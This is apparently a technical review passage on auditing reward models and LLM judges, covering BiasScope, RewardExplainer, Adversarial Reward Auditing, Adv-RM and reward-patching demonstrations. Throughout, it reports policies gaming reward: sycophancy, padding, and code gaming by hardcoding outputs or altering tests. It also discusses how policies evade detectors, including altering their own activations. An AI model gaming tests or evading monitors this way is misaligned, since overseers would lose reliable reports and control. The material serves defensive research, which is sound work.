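LLM judges have biases of their own. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for them using pairs of answers where the better one is already known, so it doesn't need a second judge. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewrites the worse answer to exploit a known bias, starting from a list of seven. The target judge then chooses between the answers and explains its choice. When it chooses wrongly, the researchers ask it to explain its reasoning further, and the teacher uses that explanation to name a new bias.

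To test each new bias, the teacher writes it into every wrong answer in JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objective labels for correctness. The bias joins the list if the judge makes more errors than before. The process runs for up to four rounds.

Across seven open models, Lai and colleagues found between 14 biases (for Qwen3-8B) and 48 (for Qwen2.5-1.5B). One was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. Adding the biases to the wrong answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. LLaMA-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

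The number of validated biases is less informative than it looks. A bias counts as validated if it raises the error rate at all, with no significance test, so one with no real effect could pass by chance almost half the time. The count also depends on how the search is run. For the same LLaMA judge, three teachers produced 29, 19 and 9 validated biases. For Mistral-7B, one round found 12 biases on a quarter of a larger dataset and 27 on the whole dataset.

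Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations for the extra errors. The first is that rewriting might accidentally correct a wrong answer, but this was rare. The share of "wrong" answers that matched the right one rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%. The second, that the rewritten answers were longer, is harder to rule out. On RewardBench, another set of answer pairs, the rewrites raised LLaMA's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting them to the length of the original answers lowered it to 27.9%. The researchers conclude that length is not the main cause. The figures could equally mean that length explains most of the increase, although shortening an answer also removes content and may make it less convincing.

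They also trained two judges on preference data with the biases written into the rejected answers. Overall error on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3% for Mistral and from 21.5% to 20.3% for LLaMA, while training on the original data made both judges worse. The overall improvement hid a decline in the area that matters most, safety, where errors rose from 13.6% to 20.2% for Mistral and from 13.5% to 15.4% for LLaMA.

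### Explaining pairs and retraining on the result

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains an "explainer" model to propose why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. A rewriter tests each proposed feature by adding it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. The method uses direct preference optimisation to train the explainer to favour proposals that pass both tests over those that do not. After training, the explainer can propose explanations for new pairs of answers without searching from scratch.

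He and colleagues tested three reward models on 300 new pairs, with three proposals per pair. The trained explainers' proposals passed both tests 38–48% of the time, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o without this training and 19–23% for a method that chose from a fixed list of features. Training helped, but more than half of the trained explainers' proposals still failed at least one test, so an audit team would need to test each proposal before acting on it.

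A proposal that passes is not necessarily a flaw, since the reward model may have good reason to favour the feature. To find flaws, the researchers collected explanations for 50 pairs scored by one of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B, and kept features that seemed unrelated to the quality of the answer. They ended up with six:

- padding
- more prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own context
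- adding applications nobody asked for
- more assertive wording
- precise-looking ranges of uncertainty

The last is a flaw only when the range has no basis, since a justified range makes an answer more useful.

For retraining, GPT-4o added these superficial features to the rejected answers in human preference data while trying to preserve their substance. The reward model then learned to score the better answer higher even when the worse one had such a feature. For comparison, He and colleagues also trained each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench measure resistance to such features, while JudgeBench measures general ability. Higher scores are better on all three.

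| Reward model | Further training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
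| | Ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced between 60% and 71% of the improvement. The targeted data helped more on JudgeBiasBench, where it added 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral beyond the gains from ordinary data. It added almost nothing for the Skywork model, which started out stronger. General ability fell slightly in two of the three models.

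### Rewrites that change more than one feature

A paired test is valid only if the two answers differ only in the feature being tested. An example from He and colleagues shows how easily this condition can be broken. A user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer muddles the facts, even implying that cattle have wings. To test whether the reward model favours direct answers, the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the front, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit made the answer both more direct and more clearly correct, so we can't tell which change raised the score.

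Comparing several rewriters can expose effects that depend on one rewriter's edits. One of Wang and colleagues' candidates was the use of long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos. This raised the score by 6.37 when GPT-5-mini did the rewriting but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two rewriters, and the candidate failed the final test. GPT-5-mini had done all the rewriting during the search, and it gave the largest effect for 12 of the 17 candidates, about twice as many as expected if the three rewriters were interchangeable. The search had probably selected some candidates because of quirks in GPT-5-mini's edits, so testing with new rewriters is as important as testing on new prompts.

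He et al. reduce unwanted changes by having a model find the exact words that carry the feature before the rewriter edits them. For removing a feature, this step raised the average score on a ten-point scale for minimal edits from 7.97 to 9.32. GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged these edits, but a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave a smaller improvement, from 8.43 to 9.19. Adding a feature was easier and scored above 9 even without this step.

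### A judge with the same bias

The search finds features on which the reward model and the judge disagree. If both favour confident wording, the judge might prefer the more confident answer in 60% of pairs, which would make J 0.6. The candidate would then fail even if confidence added 3 points to the reward. More rounds or more pairs would only confirm the wrong result. The final human check wouldn't catch the error either, because people see only the candidates the judge let through.

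A proposed flaw also fails the test if the judge is indifferent to it. Ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" raised Skywork's score by about 0.9 with every rewriter, but the judge preferred the version with the phrase in exactly half the pairs, so the proposal did not pass. A designer might still object to rewarding a policy for an empty phrase.

BiasScope suggests that some biases extend well beyond one judge. Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to build a harder test of 1,178 answer pairs, and GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them. That figure overstates how often GPT-4o would err on ordinary pairs, because the researchers kept only pairs that another strong model had already judged incorrectly. When answers are objectively right or wrong, an audit team can use correctness labels, as BiasScope does, instead of relying on a judge,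 but no such labels exist for questions of tone, tact or political balance.

### Flaws that nobody can describe

Each of these searches has to describe a possible flaw in a way that a rewriter can follow. A rewriter can easily add triple spaces between words, but some preferences have no short description. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five reward models and found that some favoured the "style" of particular language models. A style might combine many small habits of word choice, rhythm and layout. A search that proposed "sounds more formal" might find a weak effect and miss most of the pattern.

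The models tested in *One Bias After Another* included the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues searched. Fein and colleagues designed their measurements by hand and used questions with known answers, so they could detect a preference for a style without first putting it into words, but someone still had to suspect that style mattered. Wang and colleagues also tried looking inside the reward model with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, but their early attempts worked less well than searching for flaws described in words. Another option is to train an attacker with reinforcement learning, since the attacker can exploit a flaw without describing it.

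## Training an attacker and a detector against the reward model

An attacker trained with reinforcement learning writes answers, receives their scores, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Some of its high-scoring answers will be exploits, while others are simply good. In Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), Beigi and colleagues train a detector alongside the attacker to tell exploits from good answers. The attacker, called the Hacker, is a language model. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small classifier with 25 to 50 million parameters. It uses no tools and plans no search, so it is much simpler than an auditing agent. It outputs only a probability, A, that an answer is genuine.

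ARA has two stages. First the Hacker and the Auditor train against each other while the reward model stays fixed. Then the developers train the actual policy and use the Auditor to cut the reward for suspicious answers.

### Choosing examples of exploits

A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and its last layer reduces them to a single score. The Auditor takes these activations (4,096 numbers in these experiments) as input because a padded answer and a thorough one can have the same score but different activations.

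To learn the difference, the Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are answers that people preferred in the original comparisons, which Beigi and colleagues also check against a measure of correctness for the task. For the exploits, they compare each of the Hacker's answers with the preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. The activations of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one give a direction, roughly "what people liked here". The Hacker's activations minus those of the rejected answer give a second direction. C is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. G is the excess reward:

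G = max(0, (Hacker's score − preferred score) / |preferred score − rejected score|)

S = (1 − C) × G.

An answer with a high S becomes a training example of an exploit. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 6, G is 1.5. If C is 0.2, S is 1.2, and the answer probably counts as an exploit. If C is 0.95, S is only 0.075, because the Hacker went further in the direction people already liked. An answer that scores below the preferred one has an S of zero.

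The formula can miss failures when the human comparisons are biased. If annotators tended to pick longer answers, the preferred direction points partly towards length, and a padded answer can have a high C and avoid the label. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that ARA may miss failures of this kind and those caused by faults in the preference data. When the preferred and rejected answers score almost the same, the denominator of G is also tiny, so a small lead for the Hacker produces a huge G.

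### The contest between Hacker and Auditor

The Hacker trains to maximise

average of (R + λ log A) − β × KL(Hacker ‖ starting policy),

where R is the reward model's score. The logarithm is zero when the Auditor is certain that an answer is genuine and falls steeply as A approaches zero. At the default λ of 0.5, an answer with A = 0.89 loses 0.06 of its reward, one with A = 0.21 loses 0.78, and one with A = 0.01 loses 2.30. An obvious exploit therefore pays only if it raises the score by more than the penalty, which pushes the Hacker towards exploits that the Auditor misses.

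If the Auditor learned much faster than the Hacker, every attack would fail and the Hacker would have nothing to learn from. The Auditor therefore updates only once for every five Hacker updates during the first 200 steps. After that, it updates only when its average A on the Hacker's recent answers exceeds 0.5, which means that the Hacker's attacks are succeeding. The Auditor also trains on a store of 1,000 earlier exploits that it failed to catch, so that it does not forget old exploits while learning new ones. The Hacker also trains against a slowly changing average of past Auditors, which stops it from adapting to each small update.

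The strength of the attack affects how well the defence works. With λ at 0.1, the Hacker has little incentive to hide, and sycophancy in the final Llama-3.1-8B policy is 43.0% with the resulting Auditor, compared with 36.4% at the default λ. With λ at 1.0, sycophancy falls to 34.9%, but helpfulness drops by almost five points.

### Gating the reward

In the second stage, the policy trains on a gated reward, the score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's probability:

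gated reward = R × A^γ.

Beigi and colleagues set γ to 2 for sycophancy and length and to 3 for code. The Auditor's A averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. The table uses these averages and γ = 2 to compare a genuine response with an exploit that has the same score, first when that score is positive and then when it is negative.

| Answer | A | A² | Gated reward if R = 2 | Gated reward if R = −2 |
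|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.58 | −1.58 |
| Exploit | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

When scores are positive, the gate works as intended, because the exploit would need a score 18 times as high as the genuine answer's to earn the same gated reward. But when scores are negative, the gate removes almost all of the exploit's penalty and leaves most of the genuine answer's, so the policy would learn to prefer the exploit.

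Negative scores are common because the zero point of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary, and developers often rescale the scores to average zero. Beigi and colleagues do not say how they scale R before gating or what happens below zero. The first version of their paper tests the Auditor on answers with rewards above 0.85 and averages of about 0.9, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1. The problem would disappear on that scale, but nothing in the paper confirms that the policy was trained on it. Anyone who copies the method can avoid the problem by mapping the scores to positive numbers first, or by subtracting a penalty instead of multiplying. The Hacker's own objective adds its log A term to the score, so it lowers the reward for suspicious answers wherever zero is.

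A reduced reward may still encourage an exploit. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what reward to give a caught exploit in coding tasks, using a training method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. In one setting, passing the tests earns 3.5 and failing earns 0.5. If a group of 16 attempts contains four exploits that pass and 12 honest failures, the average reward is 1.25. Each exploit is 2.25 above the average, so training makes it more likely. If a reliable check catches all four and lowers their reward to 0.5, every attempt earns the average and training no longer favours the exploits. Any reward between 0.5 and 3.5 still favours them. A reversed reward of −2.5 puts each exploit 2.25 below the average, so training discourages it as strongly as it had encouraged it. In training, checks on the groups with the fewest passes drove exploits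 to near zero with the reversed reward, but with the reward of 0.5 they did no better than checks on random groups.

With those rewards, ARA's gate would give an exploit with A = 0.21 a reward of 0.15, below the 0.40 of an honest failure with A = 0.89. But an exploit with A = 0.5 would get 0.88, more than the failure. The gate therefore discourages exploits only when the Auditor detects them with fairly high confidence. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) instead discounts the advantage, which is how much better an answer did than expected. It uses the policy's hidden states to score how strongly an answer resembles a shortcut, and reduces the advantage of high-reward answers that resemble one. This removes the dependence on an arbitrary zero point, but training still pushes the policy towards the shortcut, though less strongly.

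### Results on three kinds of exploit

Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The sycophancy test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees with it. For length bias, they measured the number of tokens and the overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L). In the code gaming test, the model can pass visible unit tests by hardcoding the expected outputs or altering the tests. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves on hidden tests at the first attempt.

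The comparison methods start with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), without and with a drift penalty. ODIN separates length from other qualities inside the reward model, InfoRM filters out information that seems irrelevant to preferences, and an ensemble averages several reward models. Adv-RM retrains the reward model on attacks found through disagreement between two reward models. "Retrained on Hacker data" uses the Hacker's answers to retrain the reward model and dispenses with the gate. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

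| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Code gaming (%) | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 22.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 24.1 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with drift penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 23.5 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| ODIN | 48.4 | 67.2 | 192 | 24.3 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| InfoRM | 43.7 | 65.2 | 206 | 23.9 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
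| Ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 219 | 23.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 24.1 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retrained on Hacker data | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 23.8 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| ARA | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 25.0 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

ARA removed 93% of the increase in sycophancy that PPO had caused and 92% of the increase in length, with almost no loss of helpfulness. It removed 73% of the increase in code gaming, which left a rate nearly five times that of the starting model. The other two models show the same pattern. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B gamed the tests in 3.6% of cases before training, 55.2% after PPO and 16.2% with ARA.

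GPT-4 labelled which programs were gaming, so that measure misses any gaming GPT-4 didn't recognise. ARA also scored 1.3 points higher than PPO on the hidden tests, which don't have this weakness. That gain is much smaller than the fall in gaming, but it suggests the policy was solving at least as many problems as before.

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without any gate, already achieved about four fifths of ARA's reduction in sycophancy and nearly two thirds of its reduction in code gaming. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the exploits. The gate's main added benefit is that it keeps the policy useful, since retraining lowered helpfulness by almost nine points compared with PPO. However, retraining corrects the reward model for any policy later trained with it, while gating leaves the flaw in place, so every developer who uses the reward model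 also needs the Auditor.

### What the ablations add

Beigi and colleagues ran ablations that changed one part of the method at a time. The Auditor is trained with two objectives. One makes its probabilities match the labels. The other, a contrastive loss, pulls examples with the same label together in the Auditor's internal space and pushes the two groups apart. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the Auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, where 0.5 is chance. The average AUC was 0.82 with both objectives, 0.76 without the contrastive loss, and 0.73 with the contrastive loss alone. Weaker detection also affected the policy, whose rate of code gaming rose from 18.4% to 26.2% without the contrastive loss.

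Increasing the Auditor's size improved detection only up to about 25 million parameters for length bias, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code gaming.

In another ablation, the Hacker trained on the gated reward instead of the score plus log A, and the share of its outputs that were verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. The gated reward is high for any answer that scores well and looks genuine, so it pushes the Hacker towards writing good answers, which is useful for training a policy but not an attacker.

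### Transfer between domains

A detector would be far more useful if it also recognised exploits it wasn't trained on. The first version of the paper tested this on Llama-2-7B, with slightly different baselines from the later version. The table shows how the final policy behaved when the Auditor was trained on each domain.

| Policy's behaviour | PPO, no Auditor | PPO with drift penalty, no Auditor | Sycophancy Auditor | Length Auditor | Code Auditor | Auditor trained on all three |
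|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 72.4 | 58.3 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 54.8 | 39.2 |
| Length (tokens) | 347 | 268 | 178 | 162 | 246 | 165 |
| Code gaming (%) | 61.3 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 51.6 | 19.6 | 21.4 |

An Auditor trained on sycophancy exploits also detects length-bias exploits well, and vice versa, because the two kinds occupy nearly the same region of the reward model's activations.

Beigi and colleagues also describe the transfer to and from code gaming as substantial, because they compare it with plain PPO. PPO with a drift penalty is the fairer comparison because ARA's second stage also includes one, although the two penalties may differ in strength. Against that baseline, an Auditor trained on sycophancy does not measurably reduce code gaming (48.2% against 48.5%), and one trained on length does slightly worse. Both Auditors also detect code gaming at close to chance, with an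 AUC of 0.58 for the sycophancy Auditor and 0.55 for the length Auditor. An audit team should expect to train against each family of exploits it cares about, and the last column of the table suggests that one Auditor can learn several.

Learning to exploit generalizes more readily than learning to detect exploits. A Hacker trained only on code gaming was sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%, though nobody had rewarded it for agreeing with users.

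### A frozen detector under pressure

Beigi and colleagues report error rates of 4% to 9% for the Auditor, and AUCs of 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code. If the Auditor mislabelled at most 9% of genuine answers and 9% of exploits, it would place both members of a random pair of one genuine answer and one exploit on the correct side of its threshold at least 0.91 × 0.91 = 83% of the time, so its AUC would be at least 0.83. The AUCs for sycophancy and length are below that. The error rates and the AUCs must therefore come from different tests, and it would be unwise to plan around the error rates, which are the more favourable figures.

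The average miss rate understates the risk because optimisation will favour the exploits that the Auditor misses. With a 5% miss rate, 50 in every 1,000 exploits keep most of their reward. The gated reward rises with A, so a policy can increase it by writing better answers or by finding exploits that look genuine to the Auditor.

Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor throughout the second stage, so it cannot adapt. They argue that it has already been trained against a Hacker that was trained to evade it, and that ordinary training applies milder pressure. Their settings only partly support this. The policy has half the Hacker's learning rate, but its drift penalty is also half as strong (0.05 against 0.1), so it could move further from the starting model than the Hacker did and produce answers that the Auditor was not trained on.

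Other work on fixed detectors gives reasons for caution. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works once a policy trains against it. A policy can learn to exploit systematic errors, and simulated detectors with purely random errors did as well as or better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy. Some of the policies in that study also altered their own activations to escape a detector that read them. ARA prevents this because the Auditor reads the activations of the fixed reward model, which the policy can influence only through the text it writes. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector produced honest policies when the detector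 caught enough lies or the drift penalty was strong enough, but otherwise could produce policies that evaded the detector.

Developers could instead update the Auditor alongside the policy. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues favour adapting the evaluator as the policy changes, but warn that the two can settle into a new, better-hidden form of reward hacking, and that human preference data remains necessary. A precaution that takes less work is to watch for drift. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) fits a statistical distribution to InfoRM's internal representations of the starting policy's answers, then counts how many of the trained policy's answers are outliers at, say, the 1% level. A count well above 1% would show that the answers have changed enough that a frozen Auditor may be unreliable, but not whether they have become worse.

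ARA also needs access to the reward model's activations. A team that can only submit answers and read scores could not use the Auditor, though it could still run a search that tests described biases on pairs of answers. The evidence comes from policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. A more capable policy might find subtler exploits than an Auditor trained against a Hacker of this size could recognise.

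### Attacking through disagreement

Adv-RM finds exploits without reading activations. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train an attacker to find answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If the target gives an answer more than it gives the starting policy's average answer to that prompt, the attacker receives

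R_target − λ × R_second,

with λ between 8 and 12. Answers below that threshold always earn less. With both reward models scaled to average zero and λ at 10, an answer that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the second earns 21.5. The heavy weight on the second model matters. When the researchers weighted the two equally, the attack's success rate in a synthetic test fell from 93% to 16%, and without the threshold it fell to zero.

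They then keep only answers with unusually large disagreement, pair each with a better-than-average answer from the starting policy, and label the attack as the rejected answer. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, but the procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike.

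The attacks worked on much larger reward models than ARA's. A model with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, one with 70 billion rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and one with 340 billion rewarded answers with no punctuation.

Disagreement between the two reward models cannot expose a flaw they share. A sycophantic answer that scores 2 on each would give the attacker a reward of 2 − 10 × 2 = −18, so the attacker learns to avoid such answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Beigi and colleagues cite it to explain why Adv-RM left sycophancy at 47.6% in their comparison. The Hacker is not scored against a second reward model, so it can pursue such an exploit, provided that the Auditor's training examples label it correctly.

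Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement predicts quality. This matters for any design that uses disagreement to measure prediction uncertainty, as the Alignment Flywheel may. The correlation between disagreement and a "gold" reward model's score was close to zero (−0.05) among ordinary answers, but −0.70 among the attacks. Strong disagreement is therefore a good reason to inspect an answer, but mild disagreement is little help in judging whether the answer is bad.

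Judging whether an attack had succeeded was harder for models than for people. Human annotators judged 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model successful, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 24% for Llama 405B.

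## Confirming flaws and correcting the reward model

A suspicious answer may deserve its high score, so the score alone doesn't confirm a flaw in the reward model. In the Flywheel's patient-message demonstration, Malomgré and Simoens trace one synthetic case from suspicion to repair.

### From suspicion to repair

In the traced case, a patient asks about stopping warfarin, a blood thinner. The draft reply suggests switching to apixaban, another blood thinner. The evidence in the chart is conflicting, but the assistant proposes only a nurse's review. A red-team agent submits the case with the scoring model's signals and version number. The version matters because a later patch may have fixed the case by the time a verification agent reaches it.

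The verification agent checks the draft against the norm on unsupported medication changes. The draft contains "stop taking", and the evidence does not support that change, so the agent records a violation and names the norm. This check does not use the score, so an error in the scoring model cannot hide the violation.

Triage then groups similar breaches, for instance by the norm they break or by the similarity of their text. Each group becomes a repair job that lists the group's size, a risk score and a few representative cases. Grouping errors lead to bad patches. For example, if triage grouped advice to stop taking a medicine with advice to stop smoking, a single patch on the word "stop" would suppress both. The demonstration uses a simpler procedure that repairs at most one breach per round.

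For the warfarin case, the refinement team adds "stop taking" to a list of blocked phrases and requires a clinician's review for medication questions with weak evidence. Any reply that contains the phrase then gets a score of 0 with an uncertainty of 0.05, so the software blocks it. This patch is broader than the norm it enforces, because it also blocks a well-supported reply that uses the phrase to discuss pausing warfarin before surgery.

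Regression tests, which check that a repair has not damaged behaviour that was right before, should catch this, but only if the test set includes a well-supported reply with the same phrase. The test set therefore needs both the cases that prompted the patch and similar cases whose scores should not change.

### Release, rollout and rollback

Once a batch of patches has its signature and test results, the release manager sends it to a small share of the deployed systems, then to more, then to all. If results worsen along the way, the manager records a rollback and tells the systems to return to an earlier permitted version.

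An early stage that covers too little traffic can miss a patch's errors. Suppose a group of hospitals sends 10,000 replies a week, and a patch wrongly blocks one reply in 1,000. A one-week trial on 5% of the traffic covers 500 replies and has a 61% chance of containing no wrongly blocked reply. Rolling back restores the flaw that the batch repaired, so a hospital may then need to keep the assistant in its restricted mode until a better patch is ready.

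Neither demonstration reports a staged rollout or a rollback, so this part of the design is still untested.

### Fifteen patient messages

Malomgré and Simoens measured the effect of two batches on 15 fixed cases.

| Kind of case | Number | Before | After one batch | After two batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and safe | 6 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Unsafe medication advice | 3 | Escalate | Block | Block |
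| Unsafe reading of laboratory results | 3 | Escalate | Escalate | Block |
| Similar content, already going to a clinician | 3 | Escalate | Escalate | Allow |
| Total escalations | | 9 | 6 | 0 |

"Allow" in the fourth row means the software accepts the assistant's proposal to have a clinician review the reply, so a person still sees those three cases. In a more complex medical version with 18 cases, escalations likewise fell from 12 to 6 to 0.

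The demonstration shows that the records, roles and patches work together. It provides little evidence about finding dangerous errors, because at the start all six allowed replies were safe and the software was already holding back every unsafe one. The batches only turned cautious escalations into firm decisions.

Fifteen cases are also too few to measure an error rate. Even if the six safe replies were a random sample of real traffic, six correct results would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with wrongly blocking up to 39% of safe replies. The sample was not random, because the developers wrote the cases. The red team also drew its attacks from the same broad families as those cases, so the patches might fail on a phrase or situation outside those families.

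### One patch worked by hand

The other demonstration uses a scoring model that learned from an expert's path through a three-dimensional cube, with coordinates from −1 to 1. It involves no policy or patients. The software stores the model's scores on a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 cells, and only cells near the path should have a score. A cell scoring above 0.005 counts as accepted if it lies within 0.34 of the path, and as flawed if it lies farther away. At the start, 783 cells are accepted and 4,927 are flawed.

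Each patch subtracts a smooth bump from the scores around one flawed point:

new score = max(0, learned score − S)

S = min(1, sum over all patches of e^(−distance² / (2 × width²))).

The refinement software sets the width to half the flaw's distance beyond the 0.34 boundary, but never below 0.03 or above 0.30. In the paper's example, the flawed point scores 0.68 after earlier patches and lies 0.72 from the path. The width is (0.72 − 0.34) × 0.5 = 0.19.

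Next, the software checks the nearest accepted cell, which is 0.68 away. A batch may lower the score of any accepted cell by at most 0.10. A single patch would reach that limit at a width of 0.68 / √(−2 ln 0.10) = 0.317, and the software caps the width at 90% of this, or 0.285. The patch's width of 0.19 is below the cap, so it stays unchanged. The patch lowers the accepted cell's score by e^(−0.68² / (2 × 0.19²)) = e^(−6.40) = 0.0017. The paper gives 0.0003, but both figures are far below the limit.

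The table shows what the same patch does to flawed cells at other distances, if they also start at 0.68.

| Distance from the patch's centre | Amount subtracted | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The published distances seem illustrative, since the paper's formula for the expert path puts this point about 1.5 away from it. They still show how the method works, and they expose a weakness in how the software plans its patches. The software predicts that a patch will remove every flaw within width × √(−2 ln 0.005), here 0.62. At that distance the patch subtracts only 0.005, so a cell that scores 0.68 would remain flawed. By the demonstration's formula, this patch corrects such cells only out to about 0.17.

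The red team scans the whole grid again after every batch, so the process can tolerate these optimistic predictions. An audit team should do the same and treat predicted coverage as a forecast, although the paper's sample batch lists it among its regression evidence.

### Twelve rounds on a finite grid

After 12 rounds and 739 patches, no flawed cells were left on the grid, and all 783 accepted cells remained accepted. A simpler version, with a fixed patch width of 0.05, also preserved the accepted cells but had not converged after 25 rounds. Grid points are about 0.1 apart, so a patch that narrow lowers a neighbouring cell's reward by little more than 0.1 and removes few flaws besides its target.

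The difference is not entirely due to the width, because the 12-round run also placed up to 90 patches in a round, while the fixed-width run could place only 60. In a separate comparison on slightly different data, with both methods limited to 60 patches per round, the adaptive method still clearly won, taking 16 rounds and 834 patches.

"Preserved" is a weak standard here. Every cell with a nonzero score started above 0.86, because the developers had set all lower scores to zero. The 0.10 limit applies to each batch separately, so 12 batches could in principle remove an accepted cell's entire score. No accepted cell fell below 0.005, but a cell that dropped from 0.87 to 0.10 would also count as preserved, and a policy trained on the patched scores might learn to avoid it. A better regression test would report how much each accepted score changed.

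The demonstration would also miss a narrow flaw between grid points, because it takes each learned score from the nearest stored point. Scanning every cell is feasible only in a few dimensions, since a grid with 20 positions per dimension has 8,000 cells in three dimensions and about 10 trillion in ten. Flaws were also unusually easy to define, because a distance formula classified every cell. An audit of a language reward model would have no such formula for bad advice or flattery.

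### Where to make the correction

Patching a region is one of several ways to repair a reward model, and the best choice depends on what the team knows about the flaw.

| Repair | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the scores | The unwanted feature is easy to measure, such as length | Also changes scores where the feature was useful |
| Add a local patch | The flaw affects a narrow, recognisable class of cases | May miss neighbouring cases or block good ones |
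| Retrain on new data | The flaw recurs in many forms that no simple rule captures | Takes more work and can overcorrect |
| Edit internal features | The model represents the bias in a simple way, and the team can access its activations | Fails when the bias overlaps with useful information |
| Rewrite the judge's prompt | An LLM judge produces the reward from written criteria | New wording can open new loopholes |

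Local patches are attractive when speed matters, as in a hospital. Retraining suits broader flaws, and RewardExplainer and Adv-RM both do this with targeted data. Gating the reward leaves the reward model's flaw in place, so it does not count as correcting the model.

Score adjustment takes the least work of these repairs, but it can have large side effects. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared two versions of it with a method that edits individual neurons. One version, the length penalty, subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character. The other uses regression to estimate how the score depends on length, then subtracts the estimated effect. The table shows the FsfairX reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench, where the better answer is the more elaborately formatted one in the easy set and the plainer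 one in the hard set.

| Correction | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Length regression | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Neuron editing | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The length regression nearly reversed the bias. The reward model became much better at recognising good plain answers but much worse at recognising good elaborate ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed and would not have revealed the shift.

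### Editing features inside the reward model

The neuron-editing method looks for neurons whose activity tracks one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores an answer, the software replaces each of these neurons' activity with that neuron's median over a set of sample answers. Each neuron then has the same value for every answer, so it can no longer raise an answer's score for being longer or having more bold text.

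This method edited 1.7% of the neurons in a small reward model called GRM and under 0.1% in FsfairX. As the table shows, it caused no large trade-off in FsfairX, but it also barely changed the model. When choosing the better answers for a training set, FsfairX picked the longer answer 63.2% of the time before the edit and 63.4% after.

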